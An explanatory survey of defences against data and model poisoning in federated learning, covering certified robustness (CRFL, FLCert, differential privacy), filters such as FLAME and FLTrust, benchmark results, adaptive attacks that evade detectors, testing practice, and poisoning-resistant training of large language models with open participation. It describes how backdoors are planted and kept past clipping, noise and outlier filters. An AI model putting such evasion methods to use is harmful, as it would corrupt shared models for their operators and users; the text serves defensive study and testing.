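After the last round, the server only clips the model. It then makes many noisy copies of the clipped model, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and keeps them for all later predictions. Each copy predicts a label for an input, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. This is randomised smoothing, which researchers had previously used by adding noise to inputs instead of parameters.

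The vote shares are estimates, because another 1,000 copies would vote slightly differently. With the paper's error tolerance, the server subtracts 5.9 percentage points from the winner's share and adds them to the runner-up's. If 76% of the copies vote for 7 and 4% vote for 1, it uses about 70% and 10%. If the winner's adjusted share isn't higher than the runner-up's, the server abstains.

The proof compares the actual training run with a hypothetical one in which the attackers' data were clean. Adding noise makes the models that the two runs could produce overlap in distribution, and clipping limits how far apart the two distributions can be. If the overlap is large enough given the top label's lead over the runner-up, both runs give the same label.

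### What the certificate depends on

The certificate for an input is a radius. The prediction would have been the same with clean training data, provided that the attackers changed each poisoned example by less than the radius. If all attackers are alike, the formula is

radius = σV / (f × w × s × K × η × q × Z)

The symbols below have the values that Xie and colleagues used by default for handwritten digits, with an attack in round 10:

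| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | noise per parameter | 0.01 |
| f | number of harmful clients | 1 |
| w | each one's weight in the average | 1/20 |
| s | factor by which it enlarges its update | 10 |
| K | local training steps | 30 |
| η | local learning rate | 0.001 |
| q | poisoned share of its training examples | 5% |
| Z | largest effect of a change in the input on the gradient | 4.12 |

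V equals √(−½ ln(1 − (√a − √b)²)), where a and b are the adjusted vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. For shares of 70% and 10%, V is 0.40 and the radius is about 1.29. The backdoor pattern in the experiments had a size of 0.1, well below this radius.

A second harmful client would halve the radius to 0.64, and scaling the update by a factor of 100 instead of 10 would reduce it to 0.13. Even if all 1,000 copies made the same prediction, the radius would be only about 2.0. This limit is why certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct prediction and at least a given radius, drops to zero beyond a certain radius.

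Xie and colleagues plotted certified accuracy for digits, a larger set of digits and letters, and loan records divided by US state. More training noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered accuracy, and stronger attacks reduced the radii on all three datasets. The radii were much larger when the server used RFA, the geometric-median method, because RFA gave attackers little weight. This comparison needs some caution because the proof treats the weights as fixed, but RFA's weights depend on what clients send.

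In theory, the radius also grows with every clean round after the attack. Each such round adds a factor to the denominator of the full formula, equal to the probability that a normally distributed value lies within ρ/σ standard deviations of its mean. In the digit experiment ρ/σ was over 300, so this factor was practically 1 and extra rounds added nothing. Exact arithmetic wouldn't change that, although Xie and colleagues attribute it to numerical rounding. With ρ/σ = 2, 100 clean rounds would increase the radius about tenfold, but the noise vector would be about 44 times as long as the parameter vector of the clipped digit model, which has 7,850 parameters.

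### What the certificate leaves out

The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and all the experiments used logistic regression. The proof also assumes that the attackers all act in the same round, training on poisoned data and scaling up the result by a known factor. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for attacks at regular intervals. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, object that a single client can evade the certificate by using another kind of attack.

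The server also doesn't know f, s or q, so it has to assume values for them. The radius is valid only if the real attack is no stronger than assumed.

The published radii don't account for label changes, which is a less obvious gap. The value of Z in the experiments covers only changes to an image whose label stays the same, but the simulated attackers also changed the labels of their poisoned images to 0. The radii therefore describe only the size of the backdoor pattern.

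Voting among noisy copies of a model also does little by itself against a backdoor. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a model that was trained without clipping and that a malicious server had already backdoored. With 1,000 copies and noise of 0.01, the attack success rate fell by less than one percentage point. The test shows that a backdoor can survive in nearly all the noisy copies. It doesn't contradict CRFL's theorem, because CRFL assumes an honest server.

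### Differential privacy as a limit on each client

Differential privacy limits how much a computation's result can reveal about any one participant. In its user-level form, the result must be nearly as likely with a client's data as without them. Formally, for any set of possible results,

probability with the client ≤ e^ε × probability without the client + δ

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures. The server achieves this by clipping each client's update, adding noise to the sum, and keeping account of how the privacy loss builds up over the rounds.

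If a training result hardly depends on any one client's data, a single client can't change it much by poisoning that data. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used this observation to derive robustness certificates in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. With k harmful clients, the privacy parameter ε becomes kε, and δ also grows. The guarantee applies to neural networks and to any attack, because it assumes a limit only on the number of harmful clients.

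Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is small enough to ignore. If the server repeated the training many times with honest clients, 90% of the models would label an image as 7 and 10% would label it as 1. Three harmful clients could raise the 10% to at most e^1.5 × 10%, or 45%, so 7 would still win a vote among such models. With four harmful clients the limit is 74%, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee applies only to the vote, since one model in ten gives the wrong answer even without an attack.

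More noise lowers ε but makes the models less accurate. If halving ε to 0.25 reduced the share of models answering 7 to 60%, with the other 40% answering 1, the server couldn't guarantee the label against even one harmful client. Xie and colleagues found in experiments on images and tweets that moderately strong privacy gave the best certified predictions and very strong privacy made them worse. The certificates also covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

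They also certified a limit on how well an attack can achieve its goal, and here stronger privacy always helped. If 1% of honestly trained models gave the attacker's answer, three harmful clients could raise this to at most 4.5% at an ε of 0.5. With ten harmful clients the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. An operator who already adds noise for privacy already has this protection, but it works against only a few harmful clients unless ε is very small.

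### Voting among separately trained models

FLCert needs no noise. In its deterministic version, the server hashes each client's user ID to assign the client permanently to one of N groups. Each group trains its own model, and the N models vote on every prediction.

A harmful client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change only one vote. If 360 of 500 models label an image as 7 and 100 label it as 1, the lead is 260 votes. Each harmful client can reduce that lead by at most two, by turning a vote for 7 into a vote for 1. The label is therefore safe against up to 129 harmful clients, whatever they send and however often they take part. Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the groups train.

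FLCert used 500 groups in a test where 1,000 clients held equal shares of a set of handwritten digits. With 100 harmful clients, its certified accuracy was 81%, meaning that for at least 81% of test images, the vote was correct and no attack by 100 clients could have changed it.

However, each model learns from very little data, about two clients' worth in this case. Fewer groups would give better models but fewer votes, and the method can never tolerate N/2 or more harmful clients. If 0.1% of a million phones are harmful, the server needs over 2,000 models. Small groups are also a problem when clients' data differ, because a model trained by two hospitals may have learned nothing about the other hospitals' patients.

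A second version draws the groups at random and lets them overlap. With 20 organisations, the server could train a model for each of the 190 possible pairs. One harmful organisation would affect 19 of them, or 10%, the same share as with ten separate pairs. With many more organisations, the server can train models for only a sample of the possible groups, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

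An attacker who can register hundreds of fake accounts will still reach hundreds of groups.

### FLAME: filtering before adding noise

FLAME is designed to use less noise by first removing the most obvious harmful updates. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as grouping updates by cosine similarity, which compares their directions, then removing outliers, clipping the remaining updates and adding noise.

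Suppose four clients send (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (50, 2) and (−1, 0.2). The last points the opposite way from the others, so the filter drops it. The third passes because its direction is normal, but clipping it to the remaining updates' median length of 1 shortens it to about (1, 0.04). The average is then (0.97, 0.05), compared with (12.7, 0.6) for all four original updates. The noise only has to hide harmful updates of normal length and direction.

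The server can also use the median to scale the noise, since no update can move the average by more than the median length divided by the number of clients that remain. If the noise is proportional to this limit, it shrinks as honest updates do. The calculation is reliable only if the filter works well, though, because every harmful update that gets through adds to the shift in the average.

### Backdoors that survive the noise

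Sun and colleagues found that adding a little noise weakened a backdoor that clipping alone had not stopped. "How To Backdoor Federated Learning", which introduced model replacement, reports less encouraging results for clipping and noise on a word-prediction model with ten million parameters and 1,000 clients per round. The attacker kept its updates within the clipping limit, and the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

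With a clipping limit of 15 and noise of 0.1, the backdoor still worked a quarter of the time. If 0.1 is a standard deviation, the noise vector had a length of about 316, over 20 times that of the longest permitted update. But if 5% of clients send updates of length 15 in one direction, they can move the average by 0.75, while the noise in that direction is typically only 0.1. The total noise can therefore be large enough to overwhelm the model without hiding the attack.

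Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL on image networks with 20 clients, four of them malicious. They designed a backdoor attack that changes only a small share of the parameters and adapts its trigger to the model. At a noise level of 0.001, the new attack's success rate reached nearly 100%, while two older attacks failed on the larger of the two image sets. Adding enough noise to stop the new attack in most rounds reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by nearly half. Fang and Chen still recommend CRFL where accuracy is already satisfactory or matters less.

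Noise can even help an attacker if the clients add it themselves. In the study by Li and colleagues, each client added noise to its update before sending it, to protect its training examples. A filter can normally detect harmful updates by their similarity to one another, but with enough noise, all updates, harmful or not, differ from one another by about the same amount.

The table shows what happened to FLAME on handwritten digits, with six harmful clients among 30 and an ε of 5.

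| Harmful clients' behaviour | Harmful updates kept | Honest updates kept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send updates without noise | 2% | 70% | 11% |
| Add noise as honest clients do | 37% | 59% | 69% |
| Coordinate to exploit the noise | 92% | 44% | nearly 100% |

Across four datasets and six defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Strong additional noise from the server reduced its success on digits from 99.91% to 42.45%, but also lowered accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%, little better than guessing.

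These results don't apply when only the server adds noise, because clients' updates then contain no noise for an attacker to imitate. An operator who wants both privacy and filtering should therefore have the server add noise after filtering, if clients can trust it with their individual updates.

### Why a valid certificate and a successful attack can coexist

A certificate is a statement about one input and a defined set of attacks:

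| Method | What it limits | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| CRFL | Size of the change to each poisoned example | One coordinated round of enlarged, poisoned training on a convex model |
| User-level differential privacy | Number of harmful clients | Any |
| FLCert | Number of harmful clients | Any |

Fang and Chen's attack on CRFL was outside the set of attacks that CRFL's certificate covers, because they used neural networks and let malicious clients attack whenever the server selected them. The attack's success therefore doesn't contradict CRFL's theorem. Similarly, a successful attack by 200 malicious clients on an FLCert system with certificates for up to 100 wouldn't contradict FLCert's theorem.

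Even attacks within the limits can succeed on inputs that have no certificate, and an attacker who can choose its targets will choose from these. FLCert's certified accuracy of 81% against 100 harmful clients means that, on up to 19% of test images, those clients might change the answer or the model was already wrong.

Rare inputs are especially likely to have weak certificates. Suppose 430 of 500 models classify an ordinary photograph of a plane correctly and 30 classify it as a truck, so the label is safe against 199 harmful clients. For a plane in unusual colours, which few clients have in their data, the vote might be 230 to 200, and 15 harmful clients could be enough to change it. Wang and colleagues used this kind of input to get backdoors past clipping. Ordinary test sets contain few such images, so an operator should compute certificates for them separately. The operator should also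 compute certificates for inputs with a trigger added, because a certificate for a plain image doesn't cover an altered version.

A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. CRFL's certificate compares the model with one trained on clean data with the same noise. If the noise is so strong that both models label every image as 0, no backdoor can change the answer, so every prediction can be certified, including wrong ones.

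## Testing whether a defence works

Certificates give only partial guarantees, and most defences have no certificate. An operator therefore has to test the whole system before relying on it, using trusted or simulated clients, some of which act as attackers.

### The order of the runs

The test has four steps, all with the same data, model and number of rounds:

1. Train with plain averaging and no attack. This is the baseline.
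2. Train with the defence and no attack. Any loss of accuracy compared with the baseline is the cost of the defence.
3. Attack both systems, with several shares of harmful clients and several levels of heterogeneity.
4. Attack the defence again, as someone who knows exactly how it works.

The baseline is useful only if the honest clients train well. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) examined 15 leading papers and found that honest clients' learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings had been chosen ad hoc. In the original tests of A3FL, a backdoor attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the current model, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42%, although ordinary accuracy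 also fell by up to 9.7%. Carefully tuning the settings, with no defence, cut the time that the backdoor stayed above 50% success by up to 98.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. An operator should fix these settings before running any attack. If the defence needs its own learning rate, the operator should tune plain averaging just as carefully.

Testing the attack on plain averaging as well as on the defence shows whether the attack works at all. Qin and colleagues ran three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with one harmful client among 100 and fairly similar data across clients (alpha = 0.9). The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

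| Attack | Plain mean | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A3FL | 99.2 | 99.2 | 23.7 |
| Their own attack | 100 | 100 | 90.6 |

Neurotoxin failed against both the plain mean and clipping at 0.1, so testing with Neurotoxin alone gives no evidence that such clipping stops backdoors. With ten harmful clients, Neurotoxin reached 63.5% against the plain mean.

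The harmful shares in step 3 should include the share the operator expects, the f the rule is set to handle, and a slightly higher share to show how the defence fails. For the earlier sample of 50 phones with an f of 11, these could be 2, 11 and 13 harmful clients. Alphas of 10, 0.5 and 0.1 cover a reasonable range of heterogeneity, and it is useful to add a dataset with a natural split.

Three shares, three alphas and five attacks make 45 combinations. An operator can run each once, then repeat the few with the lowest accuracy using new random seeds, because the lowest of many noisy scores is misleadingly low. If the true accuracy were 70% in all 45 cases and chance variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest score would typically be about 65.5%.

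### What to record

The operator should measure both accuracy and attack success rate. A model that labels every image as a truck has an attack success rate of zero if the attacker wants the label "bird", but it is useless. The operator should also measure the attack success rate on the baseline model, because ordinary errors give some inputs the label the attacker wants.

The worst result matters more than the mean when the attacker can choose the attack. Suppose one defence keeps accuracy at 80% under four attacks but only 10% under a fifth, while another keeps it at 64% under all five. The first defence has a slightly higher mean, 66% against 64%, but an informed attacker would choose the fifth attack and reduce accuracy to 10%. The mean is still worth reporting because it gives some idea of how a defence copes with accidental faults and unsophisticated attackers.

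A backdoor may also outlast the attack, so a test should continue training for some time after the harmful clients stop. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients together and found that 12 reported no such follow-up. The results can differ greatly between tasks. One attack in their review still succeeded 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits after 120 rounds with only honest clients, but only 57.8% on traffic signs.

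The same review shows that a comparison between attacks can mislead if they use different numbers of harmful clients. In a distributed backdoor attack, each harmful client trains on one piece of a trigger. Earlier studies reported that splitting the trigger made the backdoor stronger, but they had compared several clients holding pieces with a single client holding the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues gave several clients the whole trigger and found that the number of clients explained most of the difference. They also found that models trained on pieces usually respond to one piece almost as well as to the complete trigger, so a test for this kind of backdoor should try each piece separately.

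### Comparing 17 defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is among the broadest tests available. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, training with either FedSGD or a form of FedAvg with equal weights. Clients held either similar data or data split with an alpha of 0.5. These combinations gave 2,040 settings.

The table shows averages in per cent for the plain mean and a selection of the defences. Eight attacks wrote harmful updates directly to reduce accuracy. The other seven were targeted, and six of them planted a backdoor.

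| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, digits | Targeted attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Centred clipping | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Krum | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
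| Multi-Krum | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bucketing | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| CRFL | 51.4 | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| FLAME | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged 71.2% across the defences. The coordinate-wise median kept accuracy close to this level under model poisoning, but more than half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against it. Krum was much better at stopping targeted attacks but worse at preserving accuracy. FLAME did fairly well on all three measures.

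FLTrust had the best accuracy under model poisoning and the lowest attack success on digits, but it needs a small clean dataset on the server. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to produce its own update. It gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all client updates to the length of the server's update and averages them, weighted by trust score.

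Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−50, 10). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the first two updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.30). The third update has no influence, whatever its length, because its trust score is 0.

FLTrust doesn't require most clients to be honest, because it compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own data. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of harmful clients from 10% to 48% on digit recognition, accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 1% with FLTrust, 20% with FLAME and 35% with Krum. But the server's data have to resemble the clients', and in this benchmark both came from the same distribution. If the server's data included no patients like a hospital's, the hospital's honest update could be at more than 90 degrees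 to the server's, and FLTrust would give it no weight.

The method is also less suited to backdoors than the digit results suggest, since nearly half of the targeted attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the harmful clients poisoned about a third of their images and labelled the rest correctly, so their updates could still point in roughly the same direction as the server's.

### What averages and untuned settings hide

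An average over attacks depends on how many of them work. On CIFAR-10, two of the seven targeted attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on average across the defences. If their success rates were as low against the plain mean, the other five must have averaged about 78% to produce the 57.9% in the table.

Averaging results across different levels of client heterogeneity also hides large differences. Under model poisoning with FedSGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy with FLAME was 74.6% when clients had similar data and 51.7% when their data differed. With Krum it fell from 65.8% to 43.9%, and with the median from 71.4% to 61.0%. Only the lower figures are relevant to an operator whose clients have dissimilar data.

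The settings may also have affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers as closely as they could, but a threshold chosen for one model may suit another badly. Some defences stopped with errors on CIFAR-10 for this reason and have no score. The attacks had the same problem. The small, steady push from *A Little Is Enough* barely reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a standard formula that made the push too small. Withstanding this attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

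Bucketing's poor result probably reflects the set-up more than the method. In the FedAvg half of the benchmark, four of 20 clients were harmful, and the server applied Krum to the group averages. Even with the smallest possible groups, pairs, 20 clients give ten averages, of which four can be corrupt. The original Krum's guarantee requires more than 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 averages, so it didn't hold.

Norm clipping is harder to judge. It reduced targeted attack success on digits by only about one point, which could mean that the threshold was too loose or that too many clients were harmful. Clipping failed for both reasons in the earlier *RoFL* tests, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. An operator can test each explanation by repeating the attack with fewer harmful clients, then with a lower threshold.

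### Six common mistakes

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six weaknesses in how researchers test them.

| Weakness | How common | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that are hard to poison | About 30% use only MNIST, the standard handwritten digits | Include harder tasks and other kinds of data, such as text |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Use natural or strongly uneven splits |
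| Slow training methods | About 40% use FedSGD | Use a method that converges quickly |
| Small groups of clients only | 76% have no cross-device test | Test at the scale of the planned system |
| Crude attacks | About 40% | Use strong attacks, including ones tailored to the defence |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Report accuracy by client and by class |

Their tests of the trimmed mean show why the dataset matters. With 20% of clients harmful and FedAvg training, the Fang attack (described below) reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used only MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean was almost immune to the attack.

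Heterogeneity had an equally large effect. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, in per cent, with 20 of 100 clients harmful.

| How clients' data differ | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet split, alpha 0.5 | 88 | 80 |
| Dirichlet split, alpha 0.1 | 86 | 59 |
| Grouped split, mild | 89 | 84 |
| Grouped split, strong | 84 | 75 |

With the Dirichlet split, lowering alpha reduced accuracy by only two points without an attack but by 21 points under attack. A stronger attack reduced accuracy further, to 51%. Clean runs at different alphas would not have revealed these losses.

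The grouped split, also common in this field, creates one group of clients per class and gives each group extra examples of that class. It reduced clean accuracy more than the Dirichlet split did but left the model much less vulnerable. Khan and colleagues explain that clients within a group still have similar data, so their updates stay close together and harmful ones stand out more. Results from papers that use different splits are therefore hard to compare, even if they all describe their data as highly heterogeneous.

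Using a fast training method can weaken some attacks but strengthen others. With FedSGD, the Fang attack lowered accuracy on digits from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it only to 96%. Khan and colleagues conclude that faster convergence gives an attacker less time. But Zhang and colleagues found that most targeted attacks were stronger when clients took several local steps, because the attacker could train the backdoor more thoroughly before sending each update. The safest choice is to test a defence with the training method and number of rounds that the operator will use.

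Overall accuracy can improve while most classes get worse. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on the balanced data, because the large class pulled it up. The average of the ten classes' separate accuracies was only 27%.

### Attackers who know the defence

Every aggregation rule accepts only some updates or gives some more weight than others. An adaptive attacker looks for the most damaging update that the rule will still accept. In most such attacks, the attacker picks a harmful direction and searches for how far the update can go in that direction.

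The Fang attack, which Minghong Fang and colleagues published in 2020, is tailored to a particular aggregation rule. The attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall in honest training and pushes it the other way. Against Krum, for example, the attacker adjusts the size of the push until Krum would select the harmful update.

An attacker can use Min-Max without knowing the aggregation rule. The harmful clients start from the mean of the honest updates and shift their own updates away from it, but stay no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A defence then can't distinguish them from unusual honest clients by distance alone.

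Heterogeneity helps this attack because the more honest updates differ, the farther a harmful one can shift without standing out. In a large model, honest updates tend to deviate from their mean in nearly perpendicular directions. If each deviation has length r, two honest updates are about 1.41r apart. A harmful update shifted from the mean by s in another perpendicular direction is about √(r² + s²) from each honest one, which is no farther than honest updates are from each other as long as s is at most r. If r doubles, the harmful update can shift twice as far. Harmful updates can also all shift in the same direction, whereas honest deviations largely cancel.

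Zhang and colleagues found the Fang attack among the most damaging on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 50.5% across the defences. Plain random noise was about as damaging, at 50.3%. That average includes the plain mean and several detectors that handle large random errors badly, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the warning about crude attacks. Tests need to include crude attacks because some defences fail them, but passing them is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

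A defence that works against simple attacks can fail when the attacker adapts to it. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It made no mistakes against simple attacks on MNIST. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that kept harmful updates close to the predictions. With 20% of clients harmful and FedSGD training, FLDetector missed every harmful client and removed 45% of the honest ones, which left the system worse off than if it had removed nobody.

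In an adaptive test, the person playing the attacker should know the aggregation rule, f and every threshold, and should have time to try several approaches. Searching for a strong attack can be slow. In the benchmark, the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training. If the adaptive attack does less damage than a standard one, the search has failed, and the operator should report the result of the standard attack.

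Testing can reasonably begin with an attacker who sees every honest update. If the defence withstands this attack, weaker versions of it are less of a concern. If the defence fails, the operator can repeat the test with an attacker who sees only the shared model and the data of the clients it controls, which is a more realistic assumption when the clients are phones.

### Closing the gap between two kinds of defence

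*Hammer and Anvil* takes the idea of an all-knowing attacker furthest and uses it to explain why so many backdoor defences fail. Its theory classifies attacks by the distance between the average harmful update and the average honest one. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work when this distance is large. Removal methods, such as further training on clean data, work when it is small, because a weak backdoor is easy to erase without damaging the rest of the model.

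An attacker can get past a defence of only one kind. Suppose further training removes any backdoor with a distance below 2, and a filter blocks any update with a distance above 5. The attacker can succeed with a distance of 3. If the filter instead blocks everything above 1.5, the two ranges overlap and the attacker can't succeed at any distance. *Hammer and Anvil* conjectures that some pairs of defences overlap in this way, but doesn't prove it.

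In the experiments, the removal method is fine-tuning. The server fine-tunes on 2,000 clean images, about as many as one client had, with a special learning-rate schedule, and clips the gradients to keep training stable. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which at most eight were harmful. A defence counts as broken when the attack success rate exceeds 50%. The last two columns are percentages with fine-tuning, measured at the number of harmful clients that broke the combination, or at eight if none did.

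| Defence | Harmful clients needed to break it | Needed with fine-tuning added | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

(Multi-Metrics ranks updates by a combination of three distance measures and keeps the best 30%.) Fine-tuning by itself failed against a single harmful client.

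Krum shows the difference between standard and adaptive attacks especially clearly. In the benchmark, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against Krum 9% of the time. In *Hammer and Anvil*, one adaptive client among 20 succeeded 97% of the time. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but an operator who chose Krum from the benchmark table alone would have badly overestimated its robustness.

The three strongest combinations also held up with an alpha of 0.5 and on handwritten digits. These are the most encouraging results against adaptive backdoors in this literature, but the 50% limit is generous, since a backdoor that works a third of the time could still do serious harm. Accuracy was also 5 to 10 points lower than without a defence.

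These tests used attacks designed for each filter alone. *Hammer and Anvil* argues that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination, but this assumes that only distance matters. A backdoor might survive fine-tuning for some other reason. One that uses rare inputs is an obvious candidate, because fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary images may not correct the model on them. An operator who adopts such a combination should test it on rare inputs and design new attacks against the two stages together.

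### Symptoms and likely causes

The pattern in a poor or suspicious test result usually narrows down the cause. Some patterns are specific to one rule. For example, Tripathi and colleagues point out that Krum may alternate between groups of similar honest clients when the clients' data differ.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is low even with plain averaging and no attack | Poorly tuned training | Tune the learning rate, batch size and local steps before testing any defence |
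| Without an attack, the defence lowers accuracy mainly for a few classes or clients | The rule discounts honest clients with unusual data | Lower f if the evidence allows it, or mix updates first |
| Accuracy swings between rounds, and different classes do well each time | Krum selects from a different group of clients each time | Record which client it selects; try Multi-Krum |
| Accuracy drops to the level of guessing soon after an attack starts | More harmful clients than f, or too many corrupt group averages | Count harmful clients in each round, before and after grouping |
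| Accuracy under attack is good early and declines late | Honest updates have shrunk relative to their spread | Add client momentum or larger batches; check whether a fixed clipping threshold has become too loose |
| An attack fails against the defence and against plain averaging | The attack is too weak or badly tuned | Strengthen it until plain averaging fails |
| Attack success is low, but so is accuracy | The model has learned too little to acquire a backdoor | Train for longer and compare defences at similar accuracy |
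| Ordinary accuracy is normal, but attack success is high on rare inputs | Few honest clients have data that would correct the model | Tighten clipping; add correctly labelled rare examples if the server has trusted data |
| A detector removes many clients when nobody is attacking | It mistakes heterogeneity for harm | Loosen it, or limit updates instead of removing clients |
| The defence passes standard attacks and fails an adaptive one | Its protection depended on the attacker not knowing the rule | Add a defence of a different kind and repeat the adaptive test |

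## Training language models with untrusted contributors

Two recent projects trained language models over the internet with clients that anyone could run, so unlike in a test, nobody knew how many clients were harmful, if any. The clients contributed computing power and trained on public text rather than private data, so honest clients' updates should have differed from one another much less than those of hospitals or phone users.

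### Gauntlet

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a system that pays clients in cryptocurrency for useful updates. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone with an internet connection could join without approval.

A server called the validator scores an update by applying a scaled-down version of it to the model and measuring how far the loss falls on a random sample of text. These scores vary too much between rounds to compare directly, so the validator ranks the five clients it tests each round and feeds the ranks into a rating system like those online games use for players.

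The validator also has to catch clients that copy other clients' work. Each client gets its own portion of text in every round. If the client trained on that portion, its update should reduce the loss more there than on other text, while a copied update should reduce it about equally on both. The validator multiplies the client's rating by a running average of this comparison, and the 15 clients with the highest results contribute to the model. Checks that need less computation cover more clients and lower the score of any client whose update is late, malformed or out of step with the current model.

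Scoring can't stop a sudden attack, because a highly rated client could send one enormous update before its rating falls. The system therefore scales all 15 updates to the same length before averaging them. It then keeps only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves up or down by the learning rate.

The sign step alone would limit the size of the change, but one client could still determine its direction. If 14 clients send +1 for a parameter and one sends −100, the sum is −86 and the parameter moves down. If all the clients' updates have equal length, the sum is 14 − 1 = 13 and the parameter moves up.

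Even with equal lengths, one client can have more influence than its share of the average suggests. Suppose all entries have the same size, and the 14 honest clients are as likely to send a plus as a minus for a given parameter. They tie 21% of the time, and the fifteenth client then decides. It therefore controls about a fifth of such parameters while supplying a fifteenth of the average. Where most honest clients agree, it changes nothing. (The real system also compresses the updates, which this arithmetic ignores.)

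Lidin and colleagues chose this method because many of the more sophisticated defences add significant overhead or slow convergence. They observed that equal scaling greatly reduced the impact of harmful clients and did not affect convergence in simulations where every client cooperated, but they gave no figures for either. They also assumed that all clients' data were alike, so that honest updates would have similar lengths. Where data differ, rescaling can reverse the direction of the average, as an earlier example showed, so their observations are weak evidence of how the method would work for a group of hospitals.

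The finished Gauntlet model scored within about half a point of a conventionally trained model on three standard tests. The comparison is approximate because clients could train on more text than the organisers asked for. The Gauntlet model was trained on an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the conventional model was trained on 120 billion.

### Covenant-72B

The same group then trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In every round, each client took 30 local steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its update. On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in a round and 16.9 contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different clients contributed over the run.

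The project kept Gauntlet's scoring but scaled updates "relative to their *median* norm", so that no abnormally large update could dominate. This could mean clipping updates to the median norm or rescaling every update to it. Either way, one client among 17 can move the average by at most about 6% of the median norm per round. There is no sign step, so the model's steps can still shrink as honest updates shrink.

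A coordinate-wise median would work poorly in this system because each client sends less than 2% of its entries, so the median for most parameters would be zero.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. Meta trained the Llama model in a data centre on nearly twice as much text and released it in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. The run shows that training with open participation can finish at this scale and produce a capable model.

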